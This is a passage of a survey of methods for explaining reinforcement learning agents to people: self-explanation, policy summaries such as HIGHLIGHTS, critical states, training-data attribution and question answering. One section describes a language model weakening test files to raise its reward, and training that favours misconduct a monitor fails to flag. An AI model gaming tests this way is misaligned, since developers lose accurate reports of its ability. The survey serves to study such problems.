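A facial expression can show that a step went well, but not what the agent is about to do. *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent describe its upcoming actions using the teacher's own instructions. For example, if a teacher has told the agent to go left, the agent could later use that phrase to announce that it is about to go left.

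The agent first has to work out what the phrase means, and it can't assume that it followed every instruction. Fukuchi and colleagues assume that it was more likely to have followed the instructions in episodes where it received a lot of reward. Their method, Instruction-based Behavior Explanation, has four steps:

1. The agent stores its states and rewards during training, along with the instruction it received at each time step. The instructions are numbers. In the experiment, −1 stands for "fall to the left", 0 for "fall straight down" and 1 for "fall to the right".
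2. It selects the episodes with the highest total reward and calculates how the state changed over n steps, Δs = s(t+n) − s(t).
3. It sorts these changes into clusters, averages the instructions that accompanied each cluster and rescales the averages.
4. To explain itself, the agent simulates its current policy for n steps, finds the cluster that matches the resulting change and shows that cluster's number.

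If a cluster contains 100 movements, and the instruction was "right" for 70 of them and "straight down" for 30, the cluster's average is 0.7 before rescaling. Three instructions can therefore produce finer distinctions, such as between a slight and a strong movement to the right.

The simulation in the last step runs the agent's current policy, so the explanation can stay up to date as the agent learns. Fukuchi and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system by Hayes and Shah, which builds a statistical model of an agent's behaviour and assumes that the policy will not change afterwards.

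They tested the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which an agent steers a rocket to a soft landing. Their agent landed on the goal in 83.3% of its attempts. Nine students watched the first 20 frames of 20 landings and predicted where the rocket would come down. Five of them saw the explanations and four did not.

The two groups differed significantly on only two landings. In one, the rocket fell in a straight line and then veered far to the right. The explanation had pointed to the right from the start, and the students who saw it made better predictions. In the other, the rocket drifted gently to the left while the explanation stayed near zero, and the students who saw it did worse. Most of the clusters described movements to the right, so they gave little detail about movements to the left. With 20 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, one significant difference is expected by chance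 alone.

The experiment also had no human teacher. A rule generated the instructions by comparing the rocket's position with the landing area, and the students watched recordings they could not influence. The agent simulated its future with the game's own engine, so its forecasts had none of the errors a robot would make in a real environment.

### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

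*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) is about robots that learn a person's preferences by asking questions. The robot shows two movements, and the person picks the one they prefer. The robot is asking for advice, but its questions also give the person clues about what it already knows.

A robot learning to put away dishes may know that it should stack them but not how high to carry them. To learn the most from one answer, it might ask a person to compare a low movement that ends with the dishes stacked and a high movement that ends with them spread out. The answer will settle the height, but the person may conclude that the robot doesn't know about stacking either.

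To avoid this, Habibian and colleagues model what a person infers from a question. They describe the robot's knowledge by z, which contains the average and the spread of each feature in the behaviour it would currently choose. A person expects the robot's questions to resemble that behaviour:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the features over the movements in question Q. In the paper's example, the robot expects a stacking distance of 0 with no spread, and a height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. If it shows two movements that both stack the dishes, one at a height of 0.2 and the other at 0.8, their means and spreads match z exactly, and the exponential is 1. If the higher movement instead leaves the dishes at a distance of 1, the stacking distance has a mean and a spread of 0.5. The squared difference is then 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5, and the exponential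 falls to 0.61. This second question fits what the robot has learned less well, so it is more likely to mislead.

The robot chooses the question with the highest sum of two terms. One is the information it expects to gain from the answer. The other is the probability that the person will infer the correct z, multiplied by a weight the designer sets. As the robot learns, it has less to gain from each answer, and its questions increasingly show what it has learned. Habibian and colleagues prove this for people who have fixed preferences and answer consistently with them.

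They first tested whether people could tell from such questions what the robot knew. In an online survey, 50 people watched a robot arm ask questions chosen only to reveal its knowledge, and they correctly judged which preferences it was unsure about. In simulations with 100 virtual users, questions chosen only to help the robot learn revealed no more about its learning than random questions did, and questions chosen only to reveal its knowledge taught it hardly faster than random ones. Questions chosen for both purposes did well at both. However, the virtual users drew their conclusions using the same model as the robot, so only the studies with people can show how well the questions communicate.

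In the first of these, ten people taught a robot arm three tasks, answering eight questions for each. They gave the learned behaviour similar ratings with informative and combined questions, but found the combined questions easier to answer, more revealing and more clearly focused on particular parts of the task.

In a second study, with ten other people, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After twelve combined questions, people recognised that the robot had learned which shelf to use and where on the shelf to put the cup, but not which cup to pick up. After twelve purely informative questions, the same people were unsure about all three. Although the groups were small, this is good evidence that a display can help teachers spot a specific gap in an agent's learning. The combined questions improved people's understanding with no apparent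 harm to the robot's learning, but they did not train the robot better.

### Comparing checkpoints

A developer may want to know what the agent has learned since the last checkpoint. Typical clips of the old and new versions can be uninformative, because both may behave the same way in most scenes. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compares any two agents by showing clips of states in which they disagree about the best action. In its user studies, people performed better with these clips than with summaries from HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that summarises each agent separately.

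Two checkpoints are two policies, so a developer can compare them the same way. The developer runs the newer checkpoint, checks what the older one would have done in each state, and saves the moments where their choices differ. For the frog that avoids water, an early checkpoint might jump onto a log where a later one hops along the bank. The clips would draw the developer's attention to the river, even though the score had gone up.

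The developer should also run the older checkpoint and look up what the newer one would choose in the states it reaches. The newer frog never gets onto a log, so its own games contain no states from the middle of the river.

Some disagreements are trivial. If two actions have nearly the same value, a small update can reverse their ranking without meaningfully affecting the agent's performance. The developer can filter these out by requiring a minimum difference in value. The remaining clips show where the behaviour has changed, but the developer still has to judge whether the change is an improvement and find out what caused it.

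### Tracing behaviour to training experience

*Training-data attribution* estimates how much particular pieces of training data contributed to a result. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023) developed a version for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded episodes. A reproducibility study of their work, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), describes how a neural network converts each episode into a list of numbers and a clustering algorithm groups similar episodes. The researchers then retrain the agent several times, leaving out a different cluster each time.

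If the agent chooses a different action after retraining without a cluster, that cluster may be responsible for the original decision. The method favours clusters whose removal changes the action a lot but the overall data set only a little. The reproducibility study covers a grid world, three Atari games and a simulated running robot. With ten clusters, the method requires ten additional training runs, which takes a lot of compute for large agents.

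When an agent collects its own data, each experience can also affect what it collects later. Without its first drowning, the frog would have played its next games differently and had different experiences. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) narrows this problem for PPO, a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience, updates the policy and then collects a new batch. The method explains a checkpoint using only records from the recent batch.

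*D'BEAST* (2026), a paper on driving agents, describes a method by Hu and Wu that compares gradients. A gradient shows how a small change in each of a network's weights would affect some quantity. Suppose a record changes two weights by 0.2 and −0.1, and an action becomes more likely when they move in the direction 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying the pairs and adding the results gives 0.10 − 0.03, or 0.07. Because the total is positive, the record made the action more likely. Hu and Wu use these scores to diagnose learning, follow how a behaviour forms and filter out records before they affect the policy.

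A drowning in game 50 may still influence the frog in game 1,000, long after it has dropped out of the recent batch. *RL-IF* (2026) therefore presents a method that traces the effect of a small change through later updates and data collection. Other methods look beyond the recent batch by replaying the recorded batches without a particular sample. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) explains that these methods keep the later batches fixed, so they do not capture the different experiences the agent would have had without that sample.

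*D'BEAST* also uses a fixed log, but replays it exactly and can remove either a whole update or just the penalty for an event. For the frog, this could separate the effect of drowning from the effect of the 10,000-point penalty, which would give the developer evidence that the size of the penalty caused the problem. The replay would still not show where the frog would have gone next with a smaller penalty.

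### Reading a language model's training episodes

A language-model agent's training episodes are mostly text, which developers can read directly. Reading them is useful because the agent's score can be as misleading as the frog's. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, the model can raise its score by weakening the tests. The learning curve would look the same as if the model had become better at programming, but the log would contain the edits to the test files.

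Nobody can read every episode in a large training run. Developers can read a random sample or use another model to flag suspicious episodes, but either approach may miss a rare habit. With random sampling, developers can at least estimate the chance of a miss. If the habit appears in one episode in 1,000, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing it. If developers also penalise everything the monitoring model flags, training will favour misconduct that the monitor fails to recognise.

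Once someone has found a habit, attribution methods can help trace it to the training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* describes I-PPO, which scores or filters whole episodes when developers refine a trained model with a PPO-like algorithm. It also describes a method for training with automatically checked rewards, which uses recorded episodes to estimate the influence of data instead of generating new ones. Developers could also ask the model what it has learned, but they would then have to check whether its description was accurate.

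### How displays of progress mislead

People can easily mistake an agent's exploration for preference. A teacher who punishes an exploratory move may discourage the agent from trying something it needs to learn about. To prevent this, the display could mark actions that the software selected at random. But showing uncertainty can also draw negative feedback. When the iCub robot moved its hand about in mid-air before pointing, people tended to give it negative feedback, even when the action that followed was correct. Matarese and Sciutti suspect that people did this because the robot seemed to need help. If the learning algorithm applies this feedback to the action that follows, the robot will learn to avoid a correct action because it hesitated beforehand.

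An explanation can also become outdated as soon as the agent updates its policy. For example, "the frog jumps at the river's edge" may be true at one checkpoint and false at the next. Recomputing the explanation, as Fukuchi and colleagues' method does, helps, but people remember what they saw before. Habibian and colleagues assume that a person combines the robot's last few questions as if its knowledge had not changed between them. If the robot learns quickly, its knowledge will have changed, and the person's understanding of it will lag behind. Labelling each explanation with its checkpoint would at least show developers which version of the agent it describes.

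Finally, teachers change their feedback as they watch the agent learn. The MIT Media Lab project page *Sophie's Kitchen* gives this as a reason to make the agent's internal state visible, since better-informed teachers may give better training. These changes in feedback also complicate learning, because standard Q-learning treats a reward as information about the task, whoever gives it. Suppose a teacher gives Sophie a reward of 1 for picking up the flour, then stops because Sophie seems to have learned it. With the experiment's learning rate of 0.3 and no later rewards, the algorithm would still lower the value of that action from 1 to 0.7 and then to 0.49, as if picking up the flour had become less worthwhile.

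A robot that looks distressed after every mistake might receive less of the criticism it needs. Most of Sophie's teachers already gave more positive than negative rewards, even early on when Sophie was doing badly, and Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that some may have felt bad about punishing it.

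## Summarising a strategy after learning

The well-tuned Frogger agent made about 288 moves per game, so its 2,000 test games contain about 576,000 moves. Watching all the games would take about 38 hours at the speed of the clips that Sequeira and Gervasio showed to people. A user deciding whether to rely on the agent may have only a few minutes. A policy summary therefore needs a rule for choosing what to show, and that rule affects what the user concludes about the agent.

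### Choosing clips by what is at stake

A user could simply watch the agent until time runs out, but much of what they saw would be routine, such as a self-driving car waiting in traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, instead pick out moments in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. They define the importance of a state as the gap between its best and worst action values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

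Their algorithm runs the trained agent in simulation and computes the importance of every state it meets. The summary holds at most k clips. Once it is full, a new state replaces the least important state in it only if the new one is more important. The algorithm also saves the steps before and after each chosen state, because a single state is hard to understand without context. To keep clips from overlapping, it then ignores the next few dozen states, even if one of them is more important.

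In their experiments, Amir and Amir used five clips from 50 simulated games. Each clip had 40 steps: the important state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it.

Suppose a frog passes through the three states below, in that order, and the summary can include only two clips. The values are invented. Any move that kills the frog earns a reward of −200 and is followed by a new frog in a state worth 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of that move is −200 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 700.

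| State | North | South | East | West | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the road, car ahead | 700 | 1,800 | 1,750 | 1,700 | 1,100 |
| On a log, facing the left lilypad | 5,900 | 3,000 | 700 | 2,900 | 5,200 |
| On a log, facing the right lilypad | 5,800 | 2,950 | 700 | 2,850 | 5,100 |

The first two states fill the summary. The third state then replaces the road state because it is more important. The user sees two successful landings and learns nothing about how the frog handles cars.

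A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV avoids this by comparing each new state with the most similar state in the summary. The right lilypad most resembles the left one and scores lower (5,100 against 5,200), so the algorithm discards the right lilypad and keeps the road. The designer has to supply the measure of similarity.

Both versions depend on the agent's estimates. For the frog that avoids water, the riverbank would count as extremely important, because the value of jumping in could be as low as −10,000. The clips would probably show the frog hopping along the bank, which is what its developer needs to see. But if an agent has never learned that something is dangerous, its values show no gap there, so the summary leaves the danger out. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise states that people consider important. They add that the measure may not make sense when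 there are many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst one.

Three agents trained on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pac-Man, and then scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people watched clips summarising two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents each time they picked the higher-scoring agent. Their odds of doing so were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of the agents' play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

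The opening clips were most misleading for the weakest and strongest agents, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest agent took more risks early on, which viewers mistook for poor play. The advantage over random clips was significant for only one of the three pairs, but a second experiment with 48 people found it for all three. In that experiment, the more diverse clips raised the odds of telling the two weakest agents apart by a factor of 4.2 compared with ordinary HIGHLIGHTS, but made no significant difference for the other pairs.

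Viewers' confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the two better agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, had a more practical decision in mind: whether to put a robot to work, and when to take over from it. They show users how the robot acts in its critical states, where it strongly prefers a few actions to all the others. If the policy gives each action a probability, a state is critical when the entropy of those probabilities falls below a threshold. If the agent has action values, a state is critical when

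max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where t is the threshold. Using the mean instead of the minimum changes which states stand out. With a car ahead, only one of the frog's four moves is bad, so the gap shrinks from 1,100 to about 313. In front of the left lilypad, one move is much better than the rest, and the gap is still 2,775. A threshold of 1,000 would therefore leave out the car, although a single wrong move there costs a life.

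The entropy version works only for an agent that was rewarded during training for acting randomly wherever the choice makes little difference. A policy that always takes its highest-valued action has zero entropy in every state, so every state would count as critical. Huang and colleagues trained their agents with such a reward but still found the action values more reliable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states, which they define in different ways.

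In their first study, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people different sets of critical states for the game Pong. They built each set by hand, with at most one error, and told one group only that the policy won 95% of the time. People who saw the paddle make a wrong move in a critical state trusted the policy significantly less than people who saw a correct set. Trust did not fall significantly when the set omitted a critical state or included one that wasn't critical. An omission is much harder to notice than a visible mistake. Almost half of the people who saw a correct set still said they would take over in a state like those they had just watched the policy handle.

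The second study used two driving policies with different amounts of training. The weaker one crashed only slightly more often (once every 640 steps, compared with 700), but it failed in a few simple traffic situations. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of each policy, grouped the most critical tenth into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each cluster. Of the 60 participants, some saw these states, some saw a minute of continuous driving and some saw random states.

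Only the people who saw critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the weaker policy than from the better one. They also reported less trust in the weaker policy, but this difference was not significant. They took over from both policies less often than the other participants did, so the summary also increased their reliance on the weaker policy.

Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but treats the wrong states as critical. They suspect it would fail in situations unlike those in its training.

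### Examples chosen to teach

Users also want to predict what the agent will do in situations that no clip shows. Some methods therefore choose examples from which a viewer could work out the rest of the policy, much as a teacher chooses exercises. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write the problem as

max ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k

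Here T is a set of k examples, each a state and the action the agent took there. M is a model of how the viewer generalises, π̂ is the policy this viewer would infer, π* is the agent's actual policy, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are.

A viewer may infer the agent's goal and then predict that the agent will do whatever serves it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers goals mathematically by finding rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best choice. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) chose examples of a robot's behaviour on the assumption that viewers reason this way, according to Lage and colleagues.

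Each choice the agent makes rules out some possible rewards. Suppose it crosses one extra grey tile to reach a blue tile, and discounting reduces the blue tile's reward to 0.9 of its full value. If w is the reward for a colour, the choice implies that 0.9 × w(blue) + w(grey) ≥ 0. If the reward for grey is −1, the reward for blue must be at least 1.11. The algorithm looks for a few examples that together rule out all the rewards the full policy would rule out.

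Other viewers may find the most similar example and expect the agent to do the same thing. This is called *imitation learning*. For these viewers, the algorithm adds one example at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces their errors in the states not yet shown.

In simulations, a summary usually worked best when the simulated viewer generalised the way the algorithm assumed. Lage and colleagues then tested 147 people on two tasks, a grid of coloured tiles and an HIV treatment simulator with the medical names disguised. After studying a summary, each person predicted nine of the agent's actions.

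| Task | Imitation summary | Reward summary | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 45% correct | 33% correct | 25% |
| Coloured grid | 38% correct | 37% correct | 20% |

In the treatment task, 78% of people described matching new cases to old ones, and the summaries designed for that kind of reasoning helped them significantly more. On the grid, the type of summary made no difference, but the 20 people who described inferring a goal got 66% right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. Most of the others' explanations were too vague to classify.

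These scores are low for summaries designed to support prediction. Simulated viewers with matching summaries got between 67% and 100% right in the same test states. One reason may be that people noticed different features from the ones the algorithm used. On the grid, some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only the colours mattered.

### Eleven ways of summarising Frogger

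Sequeira and Gervasio wanted to know which clips help people recognise an agent's limitations as well as its strengths. They called their agents optimized (well tuned), high-vision (far-sighted) and fear-water (avoids water). The high-vision agent could see 140 pixels, or three and a half hops, in its own lane, and it crossed the road so cautiously that it often ran out of moves. The table gives the mean level each agent reached and the lives it lost in 2,000 test games.

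| Agent | Mean level | Drowned | Hit by a car | Ran out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The researchers made 11 summaries of each agent from the interestingness elements in its record. Six contained four clips of one element, such as maxima or infrequent states. Three combined two clips from each end of a scale, for example two frequent and two infrequent states. One had six clips, one for each element, and the last was a single sequence of up to 80 steps from a minimum to a maximum. The other clips lasted 21 steps, or about five seconds, and none showed the level, score or remaining lives.

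Each of the 82 participants saw six of the 11 kinds of summary, with all three agents side by side. Sequeira and Gervasio called the agents "players" in the instructions and described them as different people each time, so that participants would judge each set afresh. The researchers excluded five participants who had got at most two of five quiz questions right or finished in under six minutes, leaving 77 for the analysis.

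Participants marked the regions of the screen where each agent usually spent more time and those where it needed more practice. The researchers compared these answers with how long each agent had spent in each region and how often it had died there. In the next table, 0 means that the answers matched the agent's record and 1 means that they differed as much as possible.

| Summary | Time: optimized | Time: high-vision | Time: fear-water | Practice: optimized | Practice: high-vision | Practice: fear-water |
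|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Minima | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Certain | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Uncertain | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Frequent | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Infrequent | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
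| Certain and uncertain | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One of each element | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |
| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Frequent and infrequent states together have the best row average, 0.22, and infrequent states alone have the worst, 0.48. The high-vision agent was easy to misjudge from its best moments, since a clip of a frog about to reach a lilypad does not show how long it spent crossing the road. Maxima and certain states both gave 0.70 for where the agent spent its time, compared with 0.04 for uncertain states.

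The last column is hard to interpret because Sequeira and Gervasio measured an agent's need for practice in a region by its deaths there, excluding lives lost by running out of moves. The fear-water agent never drowned, so a viewer who correctly saw that it needed to practise jumping onto logs would have been marked wrong. The measure also omits 70% of the lives the high-vision agent lost.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio first compared each agent's ratings with the levels it reached and the lives it lost. They then checked whether people had judged the three agents correctly relative to each other. Again, a score of 0 means a perfect match.

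| Summary | Level: optimized | Level: high-vision | Help: optimized | Help: high-vision | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Certain | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
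| Infrequent | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each element | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Sequence | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The table omits the individual ratings of the fear-water agent, which scored 0.98 or 0.99 with every summary. These scores are probably due to the measure rather than the viewers. The agent reached level 1 and lost all three lives in every game, so its results did not vary, and almost any set of human ratings would look completely different from them.

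Frequent states gave a perfect result for the agents' relative level but the worst result for their relative need for help. Infrequent states gave the opposite results. Combining the two gave a score of 0.06 on both questions. This is the study's clearest evidence that a summary should include both frequent and infrequent states.

More variety did not always help. With one clip of each element, people misjudged the agents' relative level and were the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused people. Half of these clips showed rare situations or an undecided agent. They call people's perceptions with this summary poor overall, but it averaged 0.27 on the questions about regions, the fourth best of the 11.

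The single sequence gave people the most confidence and a good sense of how the agents compared, but it misled them about the level the high-vision agent could reach. Confidence differed little between summaries, and the difference did not meet the 0.01 significance threshold the researchers used for the other ratings.

### Why one-sided clips mislead

A summary of an agent's best moments makes good and bad agents look alike, because an agent that reaches the lilypad in nine games out of ten and one that reaches it in one out of ten can both supply four clips of success. A summary of worst moments has the same problem, since even a very good agent has four bad moments in 2,000 games. In the Frogger study, clips of worst moments made people underestimate the optimized agent and see the fear-water agent's problems as similar to the other agents'. Viewers may treat the proportion of good and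 bad moments in a summary as information about the agent, even though the selection rule determines it.

Clips selected by importance can also hide differences between agents. Amitai and Amir point out that two agents of very different ability may produce similar HIGHLIGHTS summaries if they act alike in the most important states.

Amir and Amir asked people to choose the better of two agents, a test that won't necessarily reveal such errors. In the Frogger study, clips of certain states led people to compare agents fairly accurately, with scores of 0.09 and 0.02, but their expectations of the high-vision agent's level were far off, at 0.91. People deciding whether an agent is good enough to use need to know its absolute level, although a comparison may be enough for choosing between two products.

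Sequeira and Gervasio suggest adding figures for overall performance and short captions describing what each clip illustrates. Amir and Amir recommend telling users how likely the agent is to encounter each situation. Neither study tested these additions.

### State machines, graphs and rules

Some methods look for patterns in the agent's behaviour so that the viewer does not have to. One extracts a *finite-state machine*, a diagram of a limited number of internal states, with arrows that show which observation moves the agent from one state to another. Sequeira and Gervasio describe how Koul and colleagues did this for agents that use a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Additional networks compress the agent's memory and observations into a small set of codes, and the method builds the machine from these codes.

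The machine can show how the agent uses its memory, for example that it keeps returning to the same cycle of internal states. But Sequeira and Gervasio note that the codes are hard to interpret. A developer can test the machine by letting it play in place of the network and comparing the two scores. A good score would confirm that the machine preserves the behaviour, but this test doesn't measure whether people can understand the machine.

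A *policy graph* starts with situations that people can recognise. A developer might sort the frog's states into road, bank, river and lilypad, then add up the tallies of moves between them. If 600 of 1,000 moves from the bank ended on the bank, 300 in the river and 100 on the road, the graph would have arrows labelled 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After training, the fear-water agent's graph would have no arrow from the bank to the river, which would make the agent's fault obvious.

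The grouping discards the conditions for each move. A frog that jumps only when a log is in front of it, and always does so then, might appear in the graph as a frog that jumps 30% of the time. The graph also doesn't record how the frog reached the bank, which may affect what it does next. A developer can test the graph by comparing its predictions with games that were not used to build it.

Graphs and sequences are harder to construct for teams without a central controller, because the agents may complete their tasks in a different order each time. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes a method for summarising the order of tasks and the cooperation between agents. In the paper's user studies, people did significantly better on questions about the agents when they had both these summaries and answers to their own queries.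 This result does not show how much of the improvement came from the summaries and how much from the answers.

An even shorter summary lists only the milestones an agent tries to reach. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* gives the landmarks of Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati as an example. For Frogger, the list might contain the middle strip of grass, a log and a lilypad. A user can learn from this list where the frog is going, but not how well it avoids cars.

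A *decision tree* represents the policy as a series of simple tests, such as "if there is a log to the north, jump; otherwise, if there is a car to the north, hop south." A user can apply such rules to situations that no clip shows. However, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) points out that a simplified model becomes less accurate as it becomes easier to read. A tree with five branches must leave out many distinctions that the agent makes.

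The usual measure of a tree's accuracy is its *fidelity*, the share of states in which it picks the same action as the agent. A tree with high fidelity can still play badly. One that agrees with the optimized frog on 95% of its moves would differ about 14 times in a game of 288 moves, and if just three of those moves happen in front of cars, the tree could lose all three lives. A developer should also let the tree play and look at where it disagrees with the agent.

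Rules can also shape a policy while the agent is learning, instead of describing it afterwards. In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck* (Srivastava et al., 2026), a language model helps write a rule, the agent learns a new policy guided by that rule, and the two steps alternate. In three studies, people performed their own tasks significantly better when they had the learned rules. The method also works when a rule cannot describe the whole policy, so the agent may behave in ways that the rule leaves out.

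### Text written from the agent's record

SySLLM, a method by Admoni and colleagues, uses a separate language model to summarise an agent's behaviour. It runs the agent for 50 episodes. A program then translates each observation and action into words, such as "turn left", and adds the reward collected so far. SySLLM gives the language model this record and a description of the environment, and prompts it to identify the main patterns in the agent's behaviour.

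The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write ten summaries of each agent. They converted each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and averaged these lists. They chose the summary fifth closest to the average, because the closest ones tended to be too general and the most distant ones too tied to particular scenes.

The method was applied to seven agents in small grid worlds. One task required the agent to find a key and unlock a door. The summary of a short-sighted agent described it as following the wall on its right until it met an obstacle, a strategy that a viewer would have to piece together from many clips. For an agent that acted at random, the language model described the behaviour as unstructured and did not invent a strategy.

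Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries to compare with the machine's. Admoni and colleagues split all the summaries into individual points and gave 1 for a match and 0.5 for a partial match. If a student made six points and the machine's summary fully matched three and partly matched one, it would score 3.5 out of 6, or 58%. On average, the machine's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students' judgements supported 82% of the machine's points.

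Some of the unsupported points were probably false. One text claimed that the agent frequently checked for walls in its path and on adjacent tiles, and no expert agreed. Others may have been true, since the language model had 50 episodes to work from and the experts had two minutes.

The user study compared SySLLM's text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. The 192 participants who remained after exclusions had watched a two-minute video of an agent before rating both summaries. They rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5% preferred it for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. The later conference paper, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), reports the same figure.

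Participants then had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. The text made no significant difference to their accuracy for any of the three agents. The abstract of the 2025 paper nevertheless says that the texts "match or surpass" the clips on this task. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident.

Some participants liked the text because it told them why the agent behaved as it did. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random corners in the video and that the summary explained why. Yet the language model was given only descriptions, actions and rewards, not the agent's network or action values, so any reason it gave was a guess based on outward behaviour. The text also can't include anything that the translation program leaves out. If the captions for Frogger omitted the speed of the cars, the summary could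 not show that the frog fails when they speed up.

A stricter test is whether a text helps people predict what the agent will do. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang et al., 2026) trains language models to explain agents' decisions, using rewards from a model of how people judge explanations. Human and machine evaluators predicted the agent's decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of competing methods. This test can expose a description that sounds right but misleads, though a text can lead to good predictions and still give the wrong reason for the behaviour.

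## Answering questions about actions

A policy summary shows the behavior its selection rule picks, which may not be what puzzles the user. Someone who sees a frog hop back towards the cars will want to know why it did that, and perhaps why it didn't jump onto the log beside it.

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for answering three of the most common questions about a policy: why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take a different one, and when it takes an action. People may also ask what would happen if something were different. These questions sound alike but require different calculations.

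| Question | What the agent has to compute | Example |
|---|---|---|
| When do you do X? | The states in which the policy picks X, and a short description that fits them | When do you hop south? |
| Why X? | What in this state, or in the expected rewards, favours X | Why did you hop south just now? |
| Why not Y? | How Y compares with the chosen action | Why didn't you jump onto the log? |
| What happens if? | The likely results of an action or of a changed situation | What happens if you jump now? |

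An agent can answer a "when" question from its policy alone if its states have features people can understand. "Why not" and "what happens if" questions are harder because they concern things the agent may not have done. The agent then needs older data, a simulator or a learned model to predict the other action's results.

### Why-questions usually contain a comparison

*When to explain* (Krause and Vossen, 2020) summarises Miller's review of research on explanation in philosophy, psychology and other fields. Miller concludes that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else.

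Suppose a frog on the riverbank hops east. Someone who expected it to jump north needs to know that there was no log in front of it, while someone who expected it to hop west needs to know that the nearest log was approaching from the east. The missing log to the north does not explain why the frog chose east over west, because it is an equally good reason to go west.

A comparison also keeps the answer short, since the agent can leave out everything the two actions have in common. However, it may be unclear which alternative the user has in mind unless the question names it, as in "why east and not north?"

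Miller also concludes that a probability alone is not an explanation. A user of Cruz and colleagues' robot can compare its chances of success for going left and going right, but still doesn't know why one route is riskier.

The results of one user test fit Miller's account. In *Interactive Explanations*, 13 people questioned a bot that plays a clone of Super Mario Bros., and nine preferred to ask only "why didn't you?" questions, in which they named the action they thought was best.

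### Describing the states that match a question

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, present a system that lets robots describe their policies and answer questions from the people they work with. It has four main steps:

1. The system matches the question to a template, such as "When do you do X?", and fills in the action.
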